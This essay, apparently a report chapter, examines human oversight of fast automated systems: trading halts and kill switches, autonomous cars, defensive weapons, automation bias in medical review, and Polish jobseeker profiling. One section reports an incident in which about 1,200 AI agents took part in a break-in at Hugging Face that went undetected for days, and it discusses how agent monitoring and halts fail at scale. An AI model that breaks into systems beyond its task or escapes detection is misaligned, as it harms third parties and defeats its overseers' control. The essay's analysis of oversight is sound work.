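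At that second, an automatic control at the CME exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (IFM 2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. The control is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, so the harm keeps accelerating until something interrupts it.

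Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised. CME Group (2010) says that the pause let traders supply the orders the market needed and ultimately led to the recovery, though the exchange had an interest in saying so. The staffs of the two US market regulators were more cautious in the official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). In a passage that Drum (2010) quotes, they wrote that selling pressure partly eased during the pause and buying interest increased.

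A recovery that begins within seconds of a pause is good evidence that the pause helped, but not proof, because a pause triggered by a steep fall will often begin near the lowest price whether or not it causes the rebound. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the market could recover without the seller stopping. This fits CME's explanation that the market mainly lacked buyers and that the pause gave them time to return.

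Five seconds is too short for a committee to meet or even for a phone call. The people who designed the pause had made the judgement long before, when they chose what would trigger it and how long it would last. An official advisory committee said the pause had worked well that day but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause also applied to only one market. At about 2:45, a second shortage of buyers began in the shares of individual companies, some of which sold for a penny. An automatic halt covers only the markets its designers connect to it, and trouble can continue in any market that stays open.

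### What the trading rules require

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check each order automatically before it reaches the market. No regulator asks a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at 1,500 trades a second. The automatic checks must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and duplicates. The broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply.

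The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, take the same approach in more detail. Trading firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages their systems send. They must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. They also need a kill switch, a control that lets them cancel all outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply. A rule that does this automatically when prices cross a preset limit is called a circuit breaker.

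These tools affect different parts of the stopping-time relation. Limits on orders cap the harm, however slowly staff respond. A circuit breaker removes people from detection, decision and action. An alert shortens detection and a kill switch shortens action, but neither helps people who can't agree on whether to stop, so a firm that relies on them also needs a written rule on when to use the switch and practice in using the switch.

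The market access rule did not protect Knight, which failed more than a year after it should have been complying. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they had not asked what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, although he believed he was certifying that the controls complied. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, but Knight had not extended them to the program that failed.

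Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 one of its desks accidentally used test data to set prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system that had failed but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised this narrow response and later settled the whole case for $12 million (SEC, 2013), in the first enforcement of the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the later failure. The risk of such a loss is therefore a stronger reason than the fine to install limits, but only for firms that foresee it, and Knight did not.

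A limit also needs a safe way to handle missing information. When Citigroup's software couldn't calculate the value of the basket, it displayed a message and let the trader carry on. The software would have been safer if it had treated any order it couldn't value as too large. This would have stopped some correct orders whenever the price feed failed, but a trader can usually wait for a price or ask a colleague to confirm the total.

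### Cars and defensive weapons

Outside finance, a few seconds can still be too little time for a person who has to take over without preparation. The UN's Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed by themselves while the driver attends to something else. When the driver has to take over, the car issues a request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

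The car has to drive safely for those ten seconds and brake or steer by itself if a crash is imminent, so the regulation doesn't depend on the driver to prevent one. If the driver never responds, the car stops, which is much safer than driving on with nobody in charge.

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had no comparable arrangement. Even a warning at the moment of detection would have given the operator little more than half of the ten seconds the UN regulation allows. That might be enough for someone already watching the road, but someone who has to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel needs much longer. A designer who allows only enough time for an attentive person to react must also make sure the person stays attentive.

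Crews defending a ship against missiles have even less time to respond. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon 15 kilometres away, it will arrive in 50 seconds. The ship's defences must detect it, identify it and hit it at a safe distance within that time. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can therefore search for targets, track them and fire without an order. The crew's main decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode, given what else is flying or sailing nearby. They can also order the gun to hold fire, but they may lose the ship if they are wrong.

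Requiring a person to approve a machine's decision doesn't solve the problem of speed if the person has no time to check it. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. They had the power to hold fire, but hesitating could have killed them if the system had been right. They needed reliable information about friendly aircraft before the alarm, because they had hardly any time to look for it afterwards.

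Limits set in advance are harder to defend for weapons than in the trading cases. A firm could put a price on its trading mistakes, but a wrong shot can kill people, who cannot be compensated. The limits can cover where the weapon operates, how long its automatic mode stays on and what kinds of target it may engage. They reduce mistakes, but nobody judges each shot, so better limits will not satisfy someone who believes that a person must make each decision to kill. The case for accepting such limits is strongest where the targets are unmanned missiles and no aircraft or boats are nearby.

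### Large numbers of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can combine the speed of a trading program with a much wider range of actions. They can also run in large groups. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in a July 2026 incident that included a break-in at another company. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own agents were responsible until about five days after the break-in ended, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. The dates come from Reuters. OpenAI said the Reuters reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

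When detection takes days, even an instant stop button does little to shorten the total response time. Detection also gets harder as the number of agents grows. If a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and its monitoring software wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, the software will raise 60 false alarms an hour. If each takes someone ten minutes to rule out, ten people will be busy with false alarms all day, and a real alarm will have to wait in the same queue.

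Rare faults also become common in a large group of agents. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake in a given hour, a company with one agent might wait more than a year for an incident. With 1,000 agents, it should expect one about every ten hours. This calculation assumes that agents fail independently. Copies of the same model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake at once, which would make incidents less frequent but much larger. Agents that exchange messages can also spread a mistake to others that would not have made it alone.

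An operator who stops only the agent that raised the alarm may therefore leave the problem running. Knight's trouble began with one overlooked server out of eight. Stopping agents carries the same risk, because a halt that reaches 99% of 1,200 agents leaves 12 active. To stop them all, the company needs an up-to-date list of what is running and a single control that cuts off every agent's access to the outside world. It also needs to know what the agents have already started, such as a payment scheduled for that night.

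TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that, after the July incident, OpenAI said it would escalate problems faster and pause some activity when staff can't quickly resolve a security alert. Knight's staff, by contrast, left their system running while they looked for an explanation. A rule to pause when in doubt helps staff decide faster, provided they have the authority to follow it. But the rule only works if monitoring is accurate. At 60 false alarms an hour, the company would either pause almost continuously or soon start making exceptions.

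### What people can still control

When a system acts too fast for anyone to judge its individual acts, people can still decide beforehand what it may do, halt it as a whole, make its acts reversible and choose when it restarts. This is weaker control than approving each case. A trading firm loses little from this, because one order is much like another and the firm mainly cares about the total. A benefits office would lose much more. A limit on daily refusals might catch a software fault, but it would not help a claimant wrongly refused on a normal day.

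People can set limits without hurrying and ask others to challenge them, but they can also forget them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile, Citigroup relaxed a control that suspended orders in a stock once its price had moved by 5%, raising the threshold to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error of May 2022, more than two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. A temporary change to a limit could expire after a month unless someone renews it, so a forgotten change would revert to the stricter setting.

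People need to know less to halt a whole process than to repair it. Knight's engineers had to know how the old code worked to repair the program safely, and their mistake spread the fault to seven more servers. They could have cut the connection without that knowledge. The decision to halt should therefore belong to someone who isn't also looking for the fault, because an engineer who is close to an answer will be tempted to keep trying for another minute.

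People have more time to respond when a system's actions can be undone. If 95% of what a system does can be easily undone, permanent harm builds up at a twentieth of the overall rate, so people have 20 times as long to respond before it reaches a given level. A company could delay its agents' deletions by a day or hold their payments until the evening. The agents could then work at full speed on everything except the final step.

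But undoing an act can hurt others who relied on it. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, Knight's trades made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Cancelling all of these trades would have helped Knight and some of the investors at the expense of others who had done nothing wrong. After the flash crash, CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling or repricing clearly erroneous trades. Traders would then at least know which trades might not stand.

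### When the halt is a mistake

Automatic limits and quick halts will sometimes stop a system that was working properly. A wrong halt can make customers miss trades, leave a car stopped in a traffic lane or leave a ship undefended. Citigroup had a good reason to relax its price limit in 2020. When markets swing widely every day, a tight limit suspends many sound orders, and clients may lose money while they wait.

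People can weigh these costs in advance. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a halt if it isn't. A halt is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a wrong halt costs $1 million and a real fault would cost another $50 million, the firm should stop when the chance of a real fault is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. It should therefore stop even if it thinks 49 out of 50 such alarms are false. If a wrong halt would also cost $50 million, the threshold rises to 50%. Knight's managers, who watched unexplained positions grow by billions of dollars, could have justified waiting only if they thought disconnecting would be extremely expensive.

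The calculation is less helpful when nobody can estimate H, as with an agent that might do almost anything. It also leaves out how repeated false alarms affect the people who respond to them. After forty wrong halts in a month, someone will probably raise the limit or switch off the alarm, and the firm may then be unprotected when a real problem occurs.

The better remedy is to limit the harm that mistaken halts do. An unnecessary five-second pause does traders very little harm. Citigroup's system suspended orders in single stocks and left the rest of the firm's business alone. A halt could stop an agent from spending money or deleting files but still let it read and write drafts. Where even a short stop is dangerous, as in a moving car, designers need a safe state that the system can reach by itself.

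People still have to decide how long a halt should last. CME's market reopened automatically after five seconds, whereas the orders that Citigroup's system suspended could not resume until staff released them. Automatic reopening suits a market, where waiting is costly and traders can see the new prices. Release by a person is safer when the system may have a hidden fault, because a pause alone will not fix it. People who were too slow to supervise the trading can take the time they need to decide on a restart, but the halt costs more the longer they take. If a firm sets its conditions for restarting beforehand, such as a known cause and a successful test, it is harder for whoever is losing the most money to decide that the system is ready.

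## Information the reviewer needs

A reviewer with an hour for each case still can't correct a wrong decision if nothing in front of her shows that it is wrong. To disagree with good reason, she needs to know:

- the facts of the case, from a source other than the system itself;
- what the system used to reach its result, and what it left out;
- how often the system is wrong, and in what kinds of case;
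- what an override will do;
- what happened after earlier decisions, including the ones that people changed.

Offices easily forget to tell reviewers what an override does. A reviewer who rejects a debt may not know whether this cancels the debt, delays the letter or passes the case to another team. She also may not know whether the next overnight data run will create the same debt again. Without this information, she can't compare the harm of approving an incorrect debt with the harm of rejecting a correct one.

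Reviewers also often don't learn how their earlier decisions turned out. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* notes that many patients with depression never return to have their prescription adjusted, so clinicians usually have only patchy, anecdotal feedback on whether their prescriptions work. In lending, a bank learns which of its borrowers failed to repay, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. A loan officer will therefore find out if she was wrong to overturn a refusal, but not if she was wrong to confirm one.

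### Checking consistency and checking truth

Suppose a benefits office uses software to compare claimants' declared earnings with their tax records. A woman earned $12,000 between January and June, lost her job, and claimed benefits from July to December. She correctly declared no earnings for those months. The tax record gives only the annual total, so the software spreads it evenly over the year and assigns her $1,000 a month. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a month, so the software calculates an overpayment of $400 a month, or $2,400 over the six months.

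A reviewer who sees only this result and the tax total can confirm that 12,000 ÷ 12 = 1,000, that the claimant declared nothing and that the office's rule turns the difference into $2,400. These checks show only that the result is consistent with the software's data. To find out whether it is true, she needs to know what the claimant earned in July, and for that she needs a payslip, the employer's dates or a phone call. A second program that used the same annual total would repeat the mistake. The EDPS describes a real scheme that compared records in this way, Australia's Robodebt, which often issued debt notices without adequate human review.

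A system can also be consistent with its data but measure the wrong thing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an audit of software that selected American patients for additional care. The software used past spending on patients to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected too few Black patients. When the auditors simulated a version that measured illness directly, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse who compared a patient's score with the spending record would have found nothing wrong.

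Other faults show up only across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor can examine a patient and find that an alert is false, but missed cases produce no alert. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone monitors results over days or weeks. A reviewer also needs these longer-term results, because she can't work out the error rate from her own cases.

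### When experts see wrong advice

Expert reviewers can have the facts in front of them and still follow a wrong suggestion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The radiologists rated the following shares of mammograms correctly:

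| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient depended on the readings. Also, the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave.

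The radiologists also had a misleading picture of the system's reliability, because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A system that is wrong 26% of the time would produce such a run about once in 20 attempts. A short trial without errors is therefore weak evidence of how often a system fails.

An AI system can also mislead by giving no warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment in which 10 readers judged 60 sets of images without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases slightly less closely. On healthy cases that the tool marked by mistake, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without AI. They may have taken the absence of a mark as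 a sign that the image was healthy, but checked the marks they could see. By contrast, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, found that false marks strongly influenced inexperienced readers and had no effect on very experienced ones.

These experiments deliberately include many errors, so they can't show whether AI helps overall. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, also described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading.

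Clinicians who choose treatments have a harder task because they can't see the right answer in an image. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, written descriptions of patients and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a simulated recommendation, which was wrong in a third of the twelve. Some recommendations came with an explanation, such as a list of four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the choice. Five specialists had rated the drugs beforehand, scoring the best choice 1, a fair one 0.5 and the worst 0.

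The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. Their lowest score, 0.262, came when wrong advice arrived with the four details, so simple explanations didn't protect them from wrong advice. Such explanations may also encourage over-reliance, as the EDPS infers from the result, but the experiment doesn't show that they made matters worse. Clinicians who saw wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, and the margin of error of that score overlaps with that of the 0.262.

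General training in AI may not protect reviewers from a system's mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, yet those who saw deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm. But doctors can't learn from a general course which kinds of patient a particular system gets wrong.

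### Explanations, confidence scores and judging first

Explanations often help people more with accepting right advice than with rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of advice that people handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People also may not use the explanations they get. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found them helpful, but reported using them less often when the AI was wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the research team had wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail.

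Giving reviewers evidence they can inspect looks more promising. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check factual claims about which the AI was unsure. Only one, which showed people the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict, helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and described how it supported the verdict did not increase over-reliance. But the paper warns that selective quotation could be very persuasive. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the system chose may never learn what it missed.

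Results for confidence scores are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which such scores helped people match their trust to a model's accuracy. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from the AI's errors most often when they saw predicted probabilities, although that difference could be due to chance. In another task, they recovered most often when they saw explanations. A reviewer who knows that the AI's confidence is low still has to find the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This helped when the AI's first choice was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

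Asking people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer also has mixed support. Swaroop and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance among hurried participants. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. These are overall scores, so they don't show which group caught more of the AI's mistakes. Judging first doesn't seem to make people stubborn, since clinicians who did so improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of their cases after consulting the AI.

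Sánchez suggests that the benefit of AI depends on how easily a person can check the output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in a moment, but checking a complex diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this idea directly. If it is right, an office would do better to put the payslip next to the result than to write a longer explanation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

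The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had working controls but lacked the knowledge to use them in time. An automatic trim system, MCAS, moved the tail stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

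Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to suspect it. Two cockpit switches could cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and another crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before. The captain instead raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time MCAS lowered it again.

The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the cockpit displays showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but no message identified MCAS or the faulty sensor as the cause. Boeing had designed a warning for when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but by mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

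Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and start to correct it within about four seconds, without needing to know the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser but had not simulated the false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore did not experience the alarms that would accompany the movement in a real failure.

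After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told pilots to use the switches. The Ethiopian crew did, but by then their aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They needed to know both what the remedy was and when it would stop working.

The EDPS blames the crashes partly on over-reliance on automation, limited transparency and inadequate training. Over-reliance doesn't describe the Lion Air crew well, because they spent their last minutes fighting a system they had never heard of.

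### What people forget when they only watch

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that automation can take away the practice that gives operators skill and a sense of what is normal. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and an operator who has not been running a process needs time to work out what state it is in. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, only whether its decisions seem "acceptable".

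The same could happen in the benefits office. A clerk who used to work out claims from payslips would know that many local jobs end in June. After three years of approving the software's results, she may have forgotten this, and a new colleague may never have learned it.

The best-known recent measurement comes from a study, described by Sánchez, of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that regular use of AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". If that happened here, the doctors had lost attention as much as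 skill.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to this study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) adds that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

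A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Their odds of finding one were about 7% lower after the AI period than before it, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study estimated that the odds of detection fell by 31%.

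The Norwegian result makes a large general loss less likely but doesn't rule one out. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they had little reason to depend on it. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, although Sánchez reports that AI's benefit in an earlier trial came mainly from small growths. If doctors had become worse at finding the smallest ones, the trial would not have shown it.

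Evidence from other tasks is just as varied. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost it, and that their scores with AI overestimated what they could do alone. An employer who judges staff by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate their ability to take over. In a school mathematics experiment described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI reduced pupils' later unaided performance, but a tutoring version designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews such studies and finds effects from clearly negative to clearly positive. It suggests, without claiming proof, that the result depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking.

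The benefits office could therefore have each reviewer decide one case in ten from the original documents, without seeing the software's result. This would give her practice and show the office how well she decides cases without the software. These cases would take longer, so the office would need to give her fewer cases overall.

### A benefits case on two screens

The woman who lost her job in June might appear to her reviewer on either of these screens. The figures are invented.

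| What the reviewer needs | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | Declared income: $0. Recorded income: $1,000 a month | Tax total for the year: $12,000. Employer's record: job ended 30 June. Claimant's letter of 3 July: says the same |
| What the system used and left out | "Income mismatch" | Divided the annual total by 12. Did not use the employer's dates or the letter |
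| How often and where it errs | "Confidence: 94%" | Staff checked 200 debts like this against payslips and found 62 wrong, mostly for people who changed jobs during the year |
| What an override will do | Buttons marked "Approve" and "Other" | "Cancel" ends the debt and stops the software from creating it again. "Hold" gives the claimant 14 days to send payslips, and no money is taken |
| What happened after earlier decisions | Nothing | Of 40 similar debts approved last quarter, 12 led to appeals and 9 of those succeeded |

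The poor screen labels an estimate of $1,000 a month as a record, and the 94% might be only the software's confidence score for matching the tax record to this claimant. Together they make the debt look well supported, so a careful reviewer could take both at face value and approve it.

The better screen shows the reviewer that all the earnings came before the claim, so she can cancel the debt without knowing how the software works. It could also have her enter what the woman earned from July to December before it shows the $2,400, so that she first forms her own view from the evidence.

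A fuller screen also gives her more to read, and the EDPS warns against overloading people with information. The office could put the employment and claim dates at the top and let her open the rest when she needs it. In the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, the people who checked an AI's grading also wanted a clear account of their own role. Here one line might do, such as "Check whether this person earned money while claiming."

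Some offices will not have the employer's dates, and collecting them for every case may cost too much. These offices can still label the monthly figure as an estimate and state that the file contains no evidence of when the woman earned the money. The reviewer would then know what to ask her.

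## Permission to say no

A reviewer who has found a mistake may still not be free to correct it. Written policy usually allows her to, but managers, forms and software make it hard. She might need her manager's approval for each override, or have to explain her decision only when she rejects the machine's answer. Her screen might offer no alternative to that answer, and her employer may not have told her when to step in.

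### Jobseeker profiling in Poland

Advisers in Poland's public employment offices faced most of these obstacles. In May 2014 the labour ministry introduced a program in almost 350 local offices that sorted jobseekers by their answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and an adviser entered the other 16 during an interview. The program scored the answers and used the totals to put each person in one of three categories, called profiles.

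| Profile | Who it was for | Share of jobseekers | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified people likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Job placement and some extras, such as training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who lacked skills or education but seemed promising | About two-thirds | The widest range |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | About 30% | Special programmes, if the local office ran any |

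The shares come from AlgorithmWatch's 2019 article on the system, *Poland*. According to Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), 38% of offices ran no programme for profile III, so people in that category could end up with almost no help. Jobseekers could not appeal against a profile, and could ask for a new one only if their circumstances had changed, so most depended on the adviser to correct a wrong result.

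Formally, the adviser made the final decision. She could accept the program's result without explanation, but to change it she had to type a justification, and a message highlighted in green reminded her that the system recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that advisers changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of advisers had changed at least one. In 2014, each adviser had an average of 234 jobseekers. At a rate of 0.58%, an adviser who profiled all of them would have changed one or two results. Later figures were higher, but below 4%.

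The people who used the program didn't seem to think it was nearly always right, though that could explain such a low rate. In an official evaluation, 44% of the offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that advisers were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it.

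Advisers also had difficulty proving that a result was wrong. The ministry had adjusted the scoring to put about 60% of jobseekers in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, though the actual shares differed. A profile therefore partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, and an adviser could not tell from a jobseeker's later success or failure whether the profile had been correct.

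Advisers had good reasons to leave the results unchanged. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, so justifying a change in writing could easily have taken as long as the interview. The ministry could inspect each change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS found that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

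Advisers also lacked clear rules on when to intervene. The ministry told them in its training material that they could change a result if a jobseeker's attitude didn't seem to match his answers. It also advised them to hide the questionnaire from jobseekers, who might otherwise give false answers to get better help. An adviser who suspected a jobseeker of cheating therefore had clearer official backing for an override than one who thought the questionnaire had missed something important.

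The ministry's aims help explain the obstacles. It left the final decision to staff, but it also wanted offices across the country to decide in the same way. The offices belonged to local government and the ministry had no direct authority over them, so the software was one of its few ways to influence them. A ministry that wants uniform decisions is likely to see an override as a departure from the plan. Local managers could probably work this out and might discourage overrides without being told to.

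Some advisers changed the answers instead of the result. The questionnaire listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but homelessness was not one of them. One adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another tactic was to ensure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

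The official override rate misses these changes, so it understates how much advisers influenced the results. Their influence didn't always help the jobseeker, since a homeless person in profile III might get nothing. An auditor would have seen an ordinary answer and an ordinary score, with no sign that an adviser had decided the outcome. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to meet the jobseeker's expectations. By making open overrides difficult, the ministry got less uniformity than it wanted and a poorer record of what its staff were doing.

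The system ended for a different reason, a 2018 ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use. According to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, profiling had become routine by then, and it ended in June 2019.

### Refusals that need a reason or a signature

British immigration officials reportedly face a similar imbalance. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported, citing documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained, that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. The Home Office said a person reviews every recommendation.

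Employers can reasonably ask reviewers to explain refusals, since the explanations help them find faults in the software and catch reviewers who refuse on a whim. The EDPS, which wants stronger oversight, accepts that operators may have to explain why they reject an output. But if only refusals need explaining, a reviewer who wrongly accepts an output leaves no explanation to examine.

An employer could also ask reviewers to explain some of their acceptances. In the benefits office described earlier, a reviewer with 600 cases a day who rejects 5% of them writes 30 explanations. If the software also asked her to explain one acceptance in 19, chosen at random after she clicked, she would write another 30. At a minute each, the extra explanations would take half an hour a day. Accepting would still be quicker than refusing, but she would know that she might have to justify it.

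Requiring a manager's approval for each override is harder to judge, because it can reduce errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 35 of the 50 but also makes 19 correct ones wrong, which leaves 34 errors. Now suppose a manager checks her 54 overrides and judges four out of five correctly. He blocks about 15 of the 19 bad overrides and seven of the 35 good ones, which leaves about 26 errors, eight fewer than without his approval.

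But if the manager turns down half of all overrides, good and bad alike, about 42 errors remain. The office would make fewer errors if the reviewer decided alone. A manager who wants to avoid attention from superiors may turn down every override, which would leave all 50 errors in place.

Approval also takes time. If ten reviewers each reject 30 outputs a day and the manager spends two minutes on each request, he needs ten hours a day. He will probably fall behind or begin approving requests without reading them. Checking a sample of overrides and a sample of acceptances would take less time and show him mistakes in both.

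### Overseers who can't change anything

In some organisations, people are responsible for scrutinising a system but cannot change its results. When school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, partly using each school's past results. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that this disproportionately affected disadvantaged students.

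Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Those who could reverse the decision had not planned to, but within days of the A-level results, after students protested, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments.

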